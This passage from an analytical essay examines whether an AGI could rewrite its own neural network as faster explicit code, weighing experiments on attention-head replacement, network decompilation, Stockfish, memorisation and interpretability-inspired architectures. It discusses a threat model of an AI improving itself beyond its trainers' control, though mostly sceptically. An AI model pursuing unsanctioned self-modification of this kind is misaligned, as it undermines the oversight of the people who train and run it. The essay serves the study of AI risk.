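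Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design gives up some of a transformer's power to gain this clarity, and that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows. The design has a more basic drawback for RicG's argument, because the scenario was supposed to avoid new training runs. An AGI that already exists as an ordinary network would have to train a Discrete Transformer to imitate that network before it could use the method.

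### Replacing parts of a language model

The closest experiment so far to RicG's "grey-box" was done on real language models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaced parts of attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with three billion weights. An attention head calculates how much each token should draw on each earlier one, and carries information between them accordingly. The calculation produces a table called an attention pattern, and the researchers looked for Python programs that could produce the same table.

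They gave another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of a head's strongest connections in simple children's stories and asked for a program that would predict the pattern from the text alone. The model could revise each program once after seeing where it did best and worst. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in those three models and a fourth, BERT, cost about $150 in total. They scored each program by how much its predicted pattern overlapped with the real one, then replaced heads starting with the best matches.

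Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16 per cent in the best case. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a 16 per cent rise would bring it to 11.6. The test used the same kind of stories that the programs came from. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models could lose 30 to 40 per cent of their original patterns without doing significantly worse.

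Most of each model stayed neural. The programs replaced only the part of a quarter of the heads that produces attention patterns. The other heads, all the neurons, and the part of each converted head that carries information stayed the same. In the smallest GPT-2, which has about 124 million weights, the weights that produce those patterns are roughly 3 per cent of the total.

Many of the heads replaced first were also doing very little. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter had been removed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that these heads mostly attend to the first token and are nearly removable. In GPT-2 and the larger Llama, the programs did better than deletion at every level the researchers tested, so they preserved something useful. But on the multiple-choice questions, even GPT-2 did about equally well with either method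 until roughly half of its heads had been replaced or deleted.

The programs also don't seem to describe the heads very closely. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for a different head. A generic rule such as "attend mostly to the first token" fits many heads fairly well, but it can miss when one of them does something else. The programs work from the text, whereas the heads work from activations computed by earlier layers. So a program may reproduce a head's pattern by a different method, as ordinary arithmetic does for modular addition.

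Hayes and colleagues report no speed measurements. A simple rule about the first token could be faster than the calculation it replaces, but some programs could call ordinary grammar-parsing software, which may well take longer than a few matrix multiplications on a graphics chip. The experiment shows that a large language model can keep working when some of its parts are replaced with code, but not that the replacement makes it faster or better, or that its more important abilities would survive the same treatment.

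### A network that began as a program

The most exact conversion so far came from the weight-writing experiments of November 2026. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, using a description of the game and its source code. Astra produced all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517 on average, compared with 25 for a network of the same design that the researchers trained for 500 million steps.

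In their replication, Goworek and colleagues got scores of 514, 550 and 307 from three more of Astra's networks. They also asked Astra to write networks for two altered versions of the game, one mirrored and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra was working from the rules rather than recalling a network it had seen. The comparison with training is less impressive than it looks because the trained network was probably badly tuned. Other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned network, although their set-up may have differed.

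Goworek and colleagues suspected that Astra had devised rules and translated them into weights. Only 815 of the weights in its network are nonzero, and some are as large as 1,000, which makes its neurons behave like on/off switches. A trained network for the same game uses nearly all its weights, and none is as large as 9.

To check, they gave the original network to Claude Opus 5.5 and to Astra itself and asked each to translate it into Python. They let the models analyse the weights and the game's code with programs, but told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested, and both describe the same method of play, which ignores the bricks. Two neurons detect the ball's direction, and four others calculate which column it will land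 in, allowing for bounces. The next layer then moves the paddle to that column.

This conversion easily passes the tests of behaviour and readability. Applying a few rules about where a ball will land should also take far less computation than running a network with 20,486 weights. The conversion worked even when the models had no information about the game. The models also decompiled weaker networks that other models had written, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol could not write a strong Breakout network, but it decompiled Astra's without error.

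But these networks were unusually easy to convert because each had started as a program. Researchers had already done something similar with networks made by Tracr, a 2023 tool that compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Goworek and colleagues report no attempt to decompile a network that had learned Breakout by trial and error, which would have been a much better test of RicG's premise. When they asked Astra to read trained networks for other games, it recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules.

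The experiments also raise the question of why an AI would start with a network instead of writing the program directly. Goworek and colleagues asked several models to write a Breakout player either as a Python program or as a network.

| Model | Released | Score of its program | Average score of its networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
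| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Every model did better with a program, though the program scores come from one attempt each, and the average for Opus 5.5 counts two attempts as zero because the model ran out of space before writing any weights. The Python code that the models recovered from Astra's network averaged 503, well below the 696 Astra scored by writing code directly. For a task like this, an AI that can interpret networks doesn't need to, because it can write a better program from scratch.

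### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits programs because its screen is a grid of zeros and ones and a few rules are enough to play it well. Goworek and colleagues also chose handwritten digit recognition, a task for which nobody has a good set of rules. Astra had to write a network that takes in a 28 by 28 pixel image and names the digit, again in one reply and without tools or images to learn from.

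| Method | Digits recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Networks written by Astra, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same design, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's networks detected ink in certain regions, strokes and closed loops, and compared these features with several versions of each digit. They recognised between 74 and 86 per cent of 0s and 1s, but only about a fifth of 9s; guessing would get 10 per cent. Astra did equally well when the task was to recognise digits turned on their side, so it was not copying a known network. It had turned a general idea of what digits look like into weights that performed poorly, but better than chance.

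The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the other two methods had the images and Astra did not. RicG's AGI would also have an advantage over Astra, because it would start from a trained network that already recognises the digits. The result shows that knowing what a 9 looks like is not enough to write good rules for recognising one. It leaves open whether someone could extract such rules from the trained network, and none of the conversion experiments described here tried that on this kind of task.

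The middle row of the table gives some idea of what an extracted program might look like. The program compares the image with ten averages and chooses the closest, a procedure that is easy to read. It needs 7,840 pixel comparisons, while the trained network needs about 26,000 multiplications. It passes the tests of readability and efficiency, but it gets 18 per cent of the digits wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the network. Nearly all its information about digits is in the 7,840 numbers that make up the averages, which came from the training images. A programmer could easily rewrite the procedure, but would still need data to find better numbers.

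## Whether the program would outperform the network

An AI trying to improve itself would have no reason to adopt a program like the one that compares digits with average images, because the program's answers are much worse than the trained network's. The gain premise therefore requires the new code to beat the network it replaces, either by doing the same work faster or by giving better answers.

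### What design can reach and training cannot

In the comments on *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, RicG argued that training can't find the best algorithms. Each training step has to reduce the error a little, so training can only reach an algorithm if its half-finished versions already help. RicG compared this with evolution, which never gave animals steel bones. Steel would be stronger, but a slightly altered recipe for it doesn't produce anything similar, so evolution couldn't reach it through a series of useful intermediate stages. An engineer doesn't need those stages, because they can plan the whole thing before building any of it.

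Some efficient algorithms do seem to be like steel. A hash table, for example, lets a program find a stored item without searching for it. A fixed calculation turns the item's name into a row number. If "Paris" gives 4,817, the program stores the facts about Paris in row 4,817 and later looks there. If the calculation changes slightly, "Paris" might give 92, and the program finds something unrelated. A nearly correct hash calculation is useless, so it is hard to see how small improvements could produce a working one.

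The comparison may still exaggerate the limits of training. The modular addition network learned, through small steps, to add numbers using sines and cosines, which few people would have expected. People also design the networks they train, so they can include the equivalent of a steel part from the start and let training adapt everything around it.

RicG also argued that networks waste computation. Arithmetic is the obvious case, and RicG expected the same of planning. Whatever search procedure a large network had learned would be "really bad compared to sturdy old fashioned code". RicG admitted that nobody had written explicit code that came close to even GPT-2 at language, but thought this was because people had explored so little.

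### Why much of thinking may not shrink to code

Seth Herd agreed that both networks and brains do arithmetic very inefficiently. But he saw arithmetic as one end of a range, and thought networks were already quite efficient at most of what makes up thinking. In his view, thinking takes a lot of computation because the problems are hard.

His main example was planning. Herd was fairly sure that people plan with something like Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that tries sequences of actions and spends more time on those that have gone well so far. The procedure is short, and he accepted that a programmer could write it down. But it works well only with good estimates of which actions are relevant to the problem and how much reward each is likely to bring. Large networks supply those estimates, and Herd doubted that they would compress into an algorithm.

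Good estimates can save a planner much more work than faster code can. Suppose a planner has 30 options at each step and looks six steps ahead. It has 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to consider. If good estimates narrow the options to three at each step, only 3⁶, or 729, remain, which is a millionfold saving. If a programmer instead leaves out the estimates and makes the search code a thousand times faster, the planner can look only about two steps further ahead in the same time, because each further step multiplies the work by 30.

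Herd also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that explicit algorithms do well at things people find hard, such as chess and arithmetic, but struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and walking. Perception, language and planning in varied surroundings all depend on a very large number of loose associations, which Herd thought networks handle well and algorithms don't.

RicG replied by asking how anyone could be sure that nothing better than a neural network exists. The paradox does describe only what human programmers have managed to write. They had to work out from scratch how to recognise a face, whereas RicG's AGI would start from a network that already does it. But the gain premise then goes back to being a hope about undiscovered algorithms. RicG asked Herd for a non-trivial algorithm that works better inside a network than as code, and nobody in the thread gave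 one.

Another commenter objected that the scenario conflicts with the universal learning hypothesis, the view that the brain gets most of its abilities by applying one general learning method to different kinds of experience. The rival view, evolved modularity, is that these abilities come from many special-purpose parts that evolution shaped separately. The commenter argued that if general learning is also the more efficient way to build a mind, an AGI would have little reason to turn itself into a collection of explicit modules, because it would lose efficiency.

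RicG had not heard of the hypothesis and did not answer the objection directly. But in an exchange with Herd, RicG distinguished between a learning method and the algorithms it learns, which provides a reply. Even if a general method is the best way to acquire every skill, a skill might run better as code once it has been learned. (Code that can't keep learning has a disadvantage, which affects whether gains would compound.) The objection still has some force, because if many abilities rely on the same learned mechanism, an AGI can't extract one and rewrite it separately.

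### Chess engines

Chess allows a direct comparison, because programmers spent decades writing explicit chess code before networks replaced part of it. Stockfish, a free chess engine stronger than any human player, has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation scores how good each resulting position is.

Stockfish uses a search method called alpha-beta, which skips moves that can't affect its choice. Suppose one move leaves White a pawn ahead whatever Black does. If the engine then considers a second move and the first reply it checks wins White's rook, it can reject that move without checking Black's other replies.

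Until 2020 the evaluation was also explicit code. Experts wrote it from chess concepts such as king safety, and volunteers tuned it over a huge number of test games. On 6 August 2020 the project added a neural network, NNUE, as an alternative. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from millions of positions that a search of moderate depth had already scored, so it learned to guess roughly what a search would find without running one.

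NNUE is small and runs on ordinary processors. Its first layer adds together lists of numbers, one for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the engine subtracts the list for the old square and adds the one for the new square, without recalculating the rest. Even so, the network was slower than the code it competed with. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* puts the new version's speed at about 50 million positions per second, half that of the old one.

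Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is *d* points stronger should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game on average, counting a draw as half, so a 100-point lead means a score of about 64 per cent.

| Comparison | Elo gain | Expected score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Network against hand-written evaluation, August 2020, 60,000 games | 93 | 63% |
| The same with eight processor threads and more time, 40,000 games | 89 | 63% |
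| Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11, September 2020 | About 130 | 68% |
| Network against hand-written evaluation by 2023 | About 250 | 81% |
| Stockfish 18 against Stockfish 17 | Up to 46 | 57% |
| Stockfish 19 against Stockfish 18 | Up to 44 | 56% |

Doggers reports the rating gain for Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The 250-point gap comes from the project's documentation, as quoted in a Lichess forum post, *SF wiki exploration*. That gap is unfair to the hand-written code, because the developers had stopped improving it in 2020 while the network kept getting better. The first two rows are a fairer test. If anything, they favour the hand-written code, which had been tuned for years when the network was new. Both sides had the same amount of time, so the network won despite examining half as many positions.

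The developers kept the old evaluation for five releases, hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. They removed it in July 2023, about two months after RicG's post. Its code had made up about a quarter of the program. In their explanation, which a chess blog reposted as *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they called it probably the best evaluation of its kind but said the ideas "did not materialize". The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

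Chess evaluation is therefore a good answer to RicG's question about an algorithm that works better inside a network. It is a particular problem for RicG's position because chess is one of the tasks that should be easy for explicit algorithms, according to Moravec's paradox. RicG also can't attribute the network's advantage to graphics chips, since the games ran on ordinary processors, where hand-written code should perform best.

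The search, however, is evidence for RicG. It has stayed explicit, and the developers still improve it by editing code. Stockfish 18 has "Correction History", which adjusts the network's scores using patterns encountered during the search. The developers have also improved the network by redesigning its inputs. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The strongest chess engine is a grey-box of the kind RicG described, though programmers wrote its search themselves and didn't have to recover it from a network.

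The improved networks also needed new training. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from another engine, Leela. Training a smaller network to reproduce another's scores is called distillation, which Herd had described as probably the most efficient option for learned estimates. In RicG's scenario, by contrast, the AGI improves without further training.

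The Stockfish example compares an evaluation that experts wrote from their own knowledge of chess with NNUE, a trained network, so it doesn't test converting a network into a program. A program extracted from NNUE might play better than the one the experts wrote. But it would have to preserve what the network learned about millions of positions, and nobody has shown that this can be expressed as a set of rules that a programmer could improve.

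Planning in the real world probably depends on learned estimates even more than chess does. In chess, the rules determine exactly what position follows each move. Someone planning a research project has to predict the result of each action, which requires a learned model of the world as well as a learned sense of which outcomes are good.

### How much of a language model is stored fact

A language model also contains many facts, and rewriting can't make most of them shorter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year a Chinese university's hacking contest began. Nobody can derive that year from general knowledge. If the answer could be any of about 500 years, recording it takes about nine bits, since 2⁹ is 512.

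*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network can store. The researchers trained small language models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how many fewer bits it took to write down the strings with the model's help. As they added more strings, the reduction levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity by less than a tenth.

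The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per weight in small transformers that had to memorise random labels. For a model with eight billion weights, the two figures give a capacity of 0.8 to 3.6 gigabytes. At 40 characters a line, 3.6 gigabytes would hold 90 million lines of code. These are rough upper limits, extrapolated from much smaller networks, and a model trained on real text may not fill its capacity with separate facts. But if even a tenth of the capacity holds facts that the AGI needs, a faithful conversion would be mostly data, like the ten average images in the digit program.

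Li divides a model's weights into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Developers have learned to fit the same reasoning ability into fewer weights, and by one estimate ability per weight doubles every three and a half months. Li tested whether newer models also store more facts per weight, using up to 1,400 mostly obscure questions and 100 models with known sizes and release dates. Newer models showed no measurable gain in factual knowledge over older models of the same size. The study is a preprint by one author at a company, and it does not measure how many weights each of the three jobs uses.

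This result partly supports RicG's argument, because procedures that keep shrinking must have contained a lot of waste. But better training removed that waste without anyone interpreting the networks. An AGI would therefore gain from conversion only to the extent that it removed waste that ordinary training had left.

### Memory and reasoning in the same weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to weaken a network's memory while leaving most of its reasoning intact. They looked at how sharply the network's prediction error rises when its weights shift in a particular direction. When that direction belongs to a mechanism the network uses on nearly every text, the error rises on nearly every text. Shifting the weights in a direction that only helps the network recite one passage raises the error a lot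 on that passage and almost none elsewhere, so the average increase over many texts is small.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed the directions with the smallest average effect from parts of three layers of OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights. They compared the model's accuracy before and after.

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
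| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Common facts survived better than rare ones. The model could still name most countries' largest cities, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. In maths, the edit mainly harmed calculation. In a problem about sheep, for example, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

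These percentages show how much each ability suffers from one particular edit, not what share of the weights it uses. They suggest that arithmetic, RicG's best example of something to convert, relies on narrow parts of the network, as recalling a fact does. Ordinary software already does both well. An AGI would have more to gain from improving its logical reasoning, but that seems to rely on directions that many kinds of text share. Rewriting those directions would affect much else in the network, which is the difficulty raised in the universal learning objection.

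### A lookup table inside a network

Facts that don't compress can still take little compute to use. In an ordinary network, every layer's weights take part in computing every token, so storing the date of the hacking contest adds a little to the compute needed to write a recipe. A program with a database reads only the relevant row. Herd's argument was about how far a network's knowledge could shrink, and it doesn't rule out this saving in compute.

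Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built such a table into a language model. Their module, Engram, works as follows:

1. Take the last few tokens of the text, such as those that make up a person's name.
2. Use a fixed hash calculation to turn them into row numbers.
3. Fetch the numbers stored in those rows.
4. Compare them with the network's current activations, and reduce their influence if they don't fit the context.

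The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, started with a common design called a mixture of experts, in which about nine tenths of the weights are idle for each token. They moved some of this idle capacity into the table, keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token the same. The model predicted text best when the table had 20 to 25 per cent of the idle capacity. With about 60 per cent, it did no better than a model without a table, and with more than that, it did worse. The researchers concluded that memory can't replace computation.

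A model with 27 billion weights and the table scored 3.4 points higher on a test of general knowledge than a model without the table that used the same amount of compute. It also scored 5 points higher on hard reasoning tasks and about 3 points higher on a coding test. Cheng and colleagues say reasoning improved because the early layers no longer had to piece together familiar names and phrases, which left more of the network free for harder work.

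This is the best evidence for RicG's view of design. The hash calculation is the kind of algorithm that training is unlikely to reach by small steps, and adding it made a network better at reasoning without requiring more compute to run. But training still produced the table's contents, and the researchers trained the whole model with the table in place instead of adding one to a finished network. They also got the idea from older language software, not from reading a network's weights. And the table matches only particular sequences of tokens, which suits names and set phrases but not ideas that can be worded in many ways.

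### The speed-up from converting part of a network

Suppose an AGI converts the parts it can and leaves the rest neural. Let *f* be the share of its running cost that comes from the converted parts, and suppose their replacements run *s* times faster. If the whole system used to take one second, the unconverted parts still take 1 − *f* seconds and the converted parts now take *f*/*s*. The whole system therefore becomes faster by a factor of

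1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of running cost converted | Overall speed-up if that share runs 10 times faster | If it runs 1,000 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

The share of its computation that the AGI converts to new code matters far more than how fast that code is. If it converts 25 per cent, an algorithm that is 1,000 times faster speeds up the AGI hardly more than one that is ten times faster. To become ten times faster overall, the AGI has to convert at least 90 per cent, and to become 100 times faster, at least 99 per cent.

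Nobody has measured what share of a large model's computation could move to code. The attention-head experiment suggests the share can be small. Its programs replaced about 3 per cent of the smallest GPT-2's weights, so if computation is proportional to the number of weights, the model would run only about 3 per cent faster even if the programs took no time. Replacing a mechanism doesn't always let the AGI remove its weights either. Because of superposition, the same weights may serve other features, and the AGI would have to keep multiplying by them until it had replaced those features too.

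Graphics chips make high values of *s* harder to reach because they are better suited to matrix multiplication than to code that runs one step at a time. If an AGI replaced the part of its network that takes up 5 per cent of its running time with code that ran 1,000 times slower, the whole system would become about 51 times slower, and the AGI would presumably notice and restore the network. A grey-box can avoid losing speed only by keeping as a network whatever the chips already run well, which keeps *f* small. Code made of many independent steps would also run well on these chips, as would a table like Engram's. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's ordinary memory and lost less than 3 per cent of the model's speed.

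If the new code does exactly what the network did, the AGI will get the same answers faster, including the same mistakes. It could use the time it saves to consider more possibilities, as a chess engine does on a faster computer. But for a planner with 30 options at each step, a tenfold speed-up isn't enough to look one step further ahead unless its estimates also improve.

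## What interpretability has added to AI capability so far

Nobody has shown that a large language model gets better when someone converts part of it into code. Interpretability could still make AI more capable in other ways, such as by helping people design better networks. Researchers have argued about whether it does since December 2022, when a group based mainly at Stanford used findings about transformers to design a rival architecture.

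### H3 and Hyena

State space models were meant to reduce the computation that attention needs on long texts. An attention head compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A state space model instead processes the text in order and updates a fixed-size set of numbers with each token, so its computation grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. These models did well on audio but predicted text worse than transformers.

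In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used interpretability to look for the reason. Earlier that year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had argued that induction heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore tested small models on two exercises that require the same skill. In the first, a marker appears within a string of random symbols and again at the end, and the model must repeat the symbol that followed the marker the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2".

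| Design | Recall after a marker | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

The exercises used two-layer models, and the last column comes from 12-layer models with about 125 million weights.

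Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs could neither store a token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens that are far apart, so they built H3 to do both. H3 joins a short-term memory and a long-term memory by multiplication. When it reads the "2" in the example, its short-term memory still holds the "a" before it. H3 multiplies the "2" by a number that is large only after an "a", so the "2" enters the long-term memory. A second multiplication retrieves the "2" when the current token is "a" again.

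H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers among the H3 layers did better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. But the older Gated State Spaces design reached 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so the parts inspired by induction heads added almost nothing once a model had a little ordinary attention.

The larger hybrids also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. That gain comes from keeping a fixed-size state as the text grows, which state space models did before anyone studied induction heads.

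Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues made the exercises harder in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), with longer strings and more symbols, and used them to choose between designs. In strings of 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model recalled the right item 97.2 per cent of the time, while no other attention-free design they tested got above 3 per cent. Designs that did better on the exercises also predicted real text better. Designers therefore had a cheap test, drawn from interpretability, that could rule out a poor design before they paid for a large training run.

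A Hyena model with 355 million weights predicted text almost as well as a transformer (a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1) with about 18 per cent less training computation. Its layers ran 100 times faster than highly optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but were slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens because they used the chip less efficiently.

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced attention. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) cites Hyena among the designs that often do worse than transformers on long texts, where it was supposed to help most. Later models built on both designs, though. Mamba, a better-known state space model co-created by Tri Dao of the H3 team, simplifies H3's basic block. Hyena's successors include Evo 2, a model of DNA, where sequences can be extremely long.

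### The dispute of 2023

Some safety researchers had worried for years that interpretability would speed up AI. In 2023 a LessWrong user presented H3 as the first real example. People who shared the worry argued that any insight into networks can help make them safer or more capable. They expected capability work to get most of the benefit because it is easier and employs more people.

Others were less alarmed, pointing out that none of the advances researchers had previously credited to interpretability had reached the leading models. They expected that H3 wouldn't either, because of the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods given more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. When asked for exceptions other than attention, one of them named better ways of encoding word positions and two standard components that make deep networks easier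 to train.

The same commenter warned against taking much comfort from the record, since a single success could still matter a great deal. Few new designs of any origin survive, so a run of failures is weak evidence against interpretability as a source of them. If one idea in 50 lasts, for example, ten ideas inspired by interpretability would all fail about 82 per cent of the time, even if they were as good as any others.

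In another online exchange that year, a sceptic claimed that interpretability had so far added almost nothing to capability, and asked for one substantial, leading advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone replied that the Hyena architecture would qualify if it delivered the long contexts it promised. Language models soon handled much longer texts, but the leading ones used attention rather than Hyena.

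The challenge is hard to meet partly because of the word "decisively". Engineers often find improvements by trial and error, so showing that an insight was decisive requires knowing whether they would have found the same improvement without it.

### Answers since then

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts, lists examples of interpretability improving models. In the oldest, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what each layer of a leading image network detected. The pictures revealed faults in the early layers. They changed the size and spacing of the filters there, trained the new design, and got a better classifier. This example meets the sceptic's challenge fairly well, though the network was far smaller than today's.

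Potts also credits interpretability with the move to new ways of encoding word positions, which helped make long contexts possible. He describes this research as guided by interpretability "in a broad sense". That definition covers almost any careful look at a network, so it makes the claim that interpretability improves AI much easier to defend. It also makes the claim less relevant to RicG's scenario, in which someone has to recover the algorithm, not just notice that something is going wrong.

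### Attention sinks

Potts's strongest example is the study of attention sinks. The attention a head gives to the tokens must add up to 1, even when none of them is useful. Many heads therefore put nearly all of it on the first token, from which they carry very little information. Researchers named this pattern in 2023. Others found that vision transformers use unimportant image patches in a similar way, and improved those networks by adding blank tokens to take the patches' place in this role.

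In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a gate after each attention head. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 calculated from the current token. This gives the model another way to shrink a head's output toward zero when that output isn't useful. The researchers tested the gates on a model with 15 billion weights.

| Version of the model | Share of attention on the first token | Perplexity | General knowledge test (MMLU) |
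|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 16 more attention heads, no gate | | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Gate on every number a head outputs | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The extra heads and the full gate each added about 200 million weights, but the extra heads helped much less. A single gate per head added only 1.6 million weights.

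The last row is a good test of the explanation because a gate that can't go below 0.5 can't turn a head off. The attention sinks came back in this version, but it still achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to a different effect. Each head multiplies its information by two matrices in a row, which is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, and any gate between them allows more complicated calculations.

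Gated models also trained more stably. At one high learning rate, training worked well with the gate but failed completely without it. The largest gain came when the researchers extended a smaller model's context to 128,000 tokens, where it scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark with the gate and 31.7 without. Before the extension, the scores at 32,000 tokens were nearly equal, so the sinks did little harm at lengths the model had trained on.

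It is debatable how much of this is due to interpretability. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, picked the best, and then worked out why it performed so well. But Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that gates reduce extreme concentrations of attention in smaller models, and they had reasoned from the function of the attention heads. The Qwen team at Alibaba, which led the 2025 work, went on to use the gate in its Qwen3-Next model. The gate is probably the best answer to sceptics so far, because it is a modest but real improvement in a widely used family of models, and the study of networks' internals clearly contributed to it.

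The insight doesn't help RicG's argument much, however, because it led to a new design, and the team had to train a network with that design from scratch. RicG's AGI was supposed to improve without a new training run.

### Making a finished network cheaper to run

Some insights apply to existing networks. As a language model generates text, it stores numbers for every earlier token for its attention heads to use. For Llama-3-8B, storing these numbers for a million tokens takes at least 137 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip can hold.

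Xiao and colleagues reduced this by sorting heads according to what they do. "Retrieval heads" search the whole text for relevant words. Most heads are "streaming heads", which look mainly at the first few tokens and the latest ones, so they can manage without the rest. The researchers identified the two kinds as follows:

1. Give each head (or group of heads that share storage) a number α, starting at 1. Its output becomes α times its normal output plus 1 − α times its output when it sees only the first and latest tokens.
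2. Hide ten random passkeys in a long text and have the model repeat them. Adjust the α values, and nothing else, to make them as small as possible while keeping the model's final activations close to the original ones.
3. Let heads with a high α see the whole text. For the others, store only the first and latest tokens.

The adjustment took a few hours on eight chips and left the model's own weights unchanged. An older Llama model needed up to 2.55 times less memory and generated text up to 2.18 times as fast. Newer models, whose heads already share storage, needed up to 1.67 times less memory and ran up to 1.50 times as fast. Accuracy hardly fell. Storing numbers less precisely as well let Llama-3-8B handle 3.3 million tokens on one chip.

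This is a grey box in a small way. An explicit rule, "look only at the first and latest tokens", replaces part of what the streaming heads had learned. Unlike the attention programs that Hayes and colleagues wrote, it comes with a measured increase in speed. But the rule only skips calculations that made little difference. Each head's weights still determine how it divides its attention among the remaining tokens, and the model gives much the same answers as before. The rule also saves little on short texts, which have few middle tokens to drop.

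The method also needed little understanding of the heads. Xiao and colleagues got better results by measuring how much the output changed when they restricted a head than by studying its attention pattern.

GPT-6 Astra's edit to stop a small Qwen model from looping went further, because it raised the trained model's score without retraining it. But the edit only repaired a fault that kept the model from using abilities it already had.

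### A learned algorithm rewritten by hand

The case most like RicG's scenario began with an attempt to explain how transformers learn from their prompts. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed its own hidden rule, which the network had to work out from the numbers it had seen.

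"Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers" gives evidence that training can produce a second learning algorithm inside a network, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. This algorithm resembles gradient descent, the step-by-step method people use to train networks. For example, if each number in the sequence 1, 2, 4 is φ times the one before, gradient descent can find φ. If it starts at φ = 0 and shifts by a tenth of the gradient each time, its guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, getting closer to 2. The paper proves that one simplified attention layer can perform one such step. It also gives evidence that trained networks did something similar, with early layers placing neighbouring numbers side by side and later layers using these pairs to improve a prediction.

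For this kind of problem, the method of least squares is a better algorithm than gradient descent because it gives the best φ directly. It multiplies each number by the one after it, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squares of the earlier numbers: (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/(1² + 2²) = 2. The researchers designed a "mesa-layer" that computes this exact answer, so that a network would not need many layers to approach it gradually.

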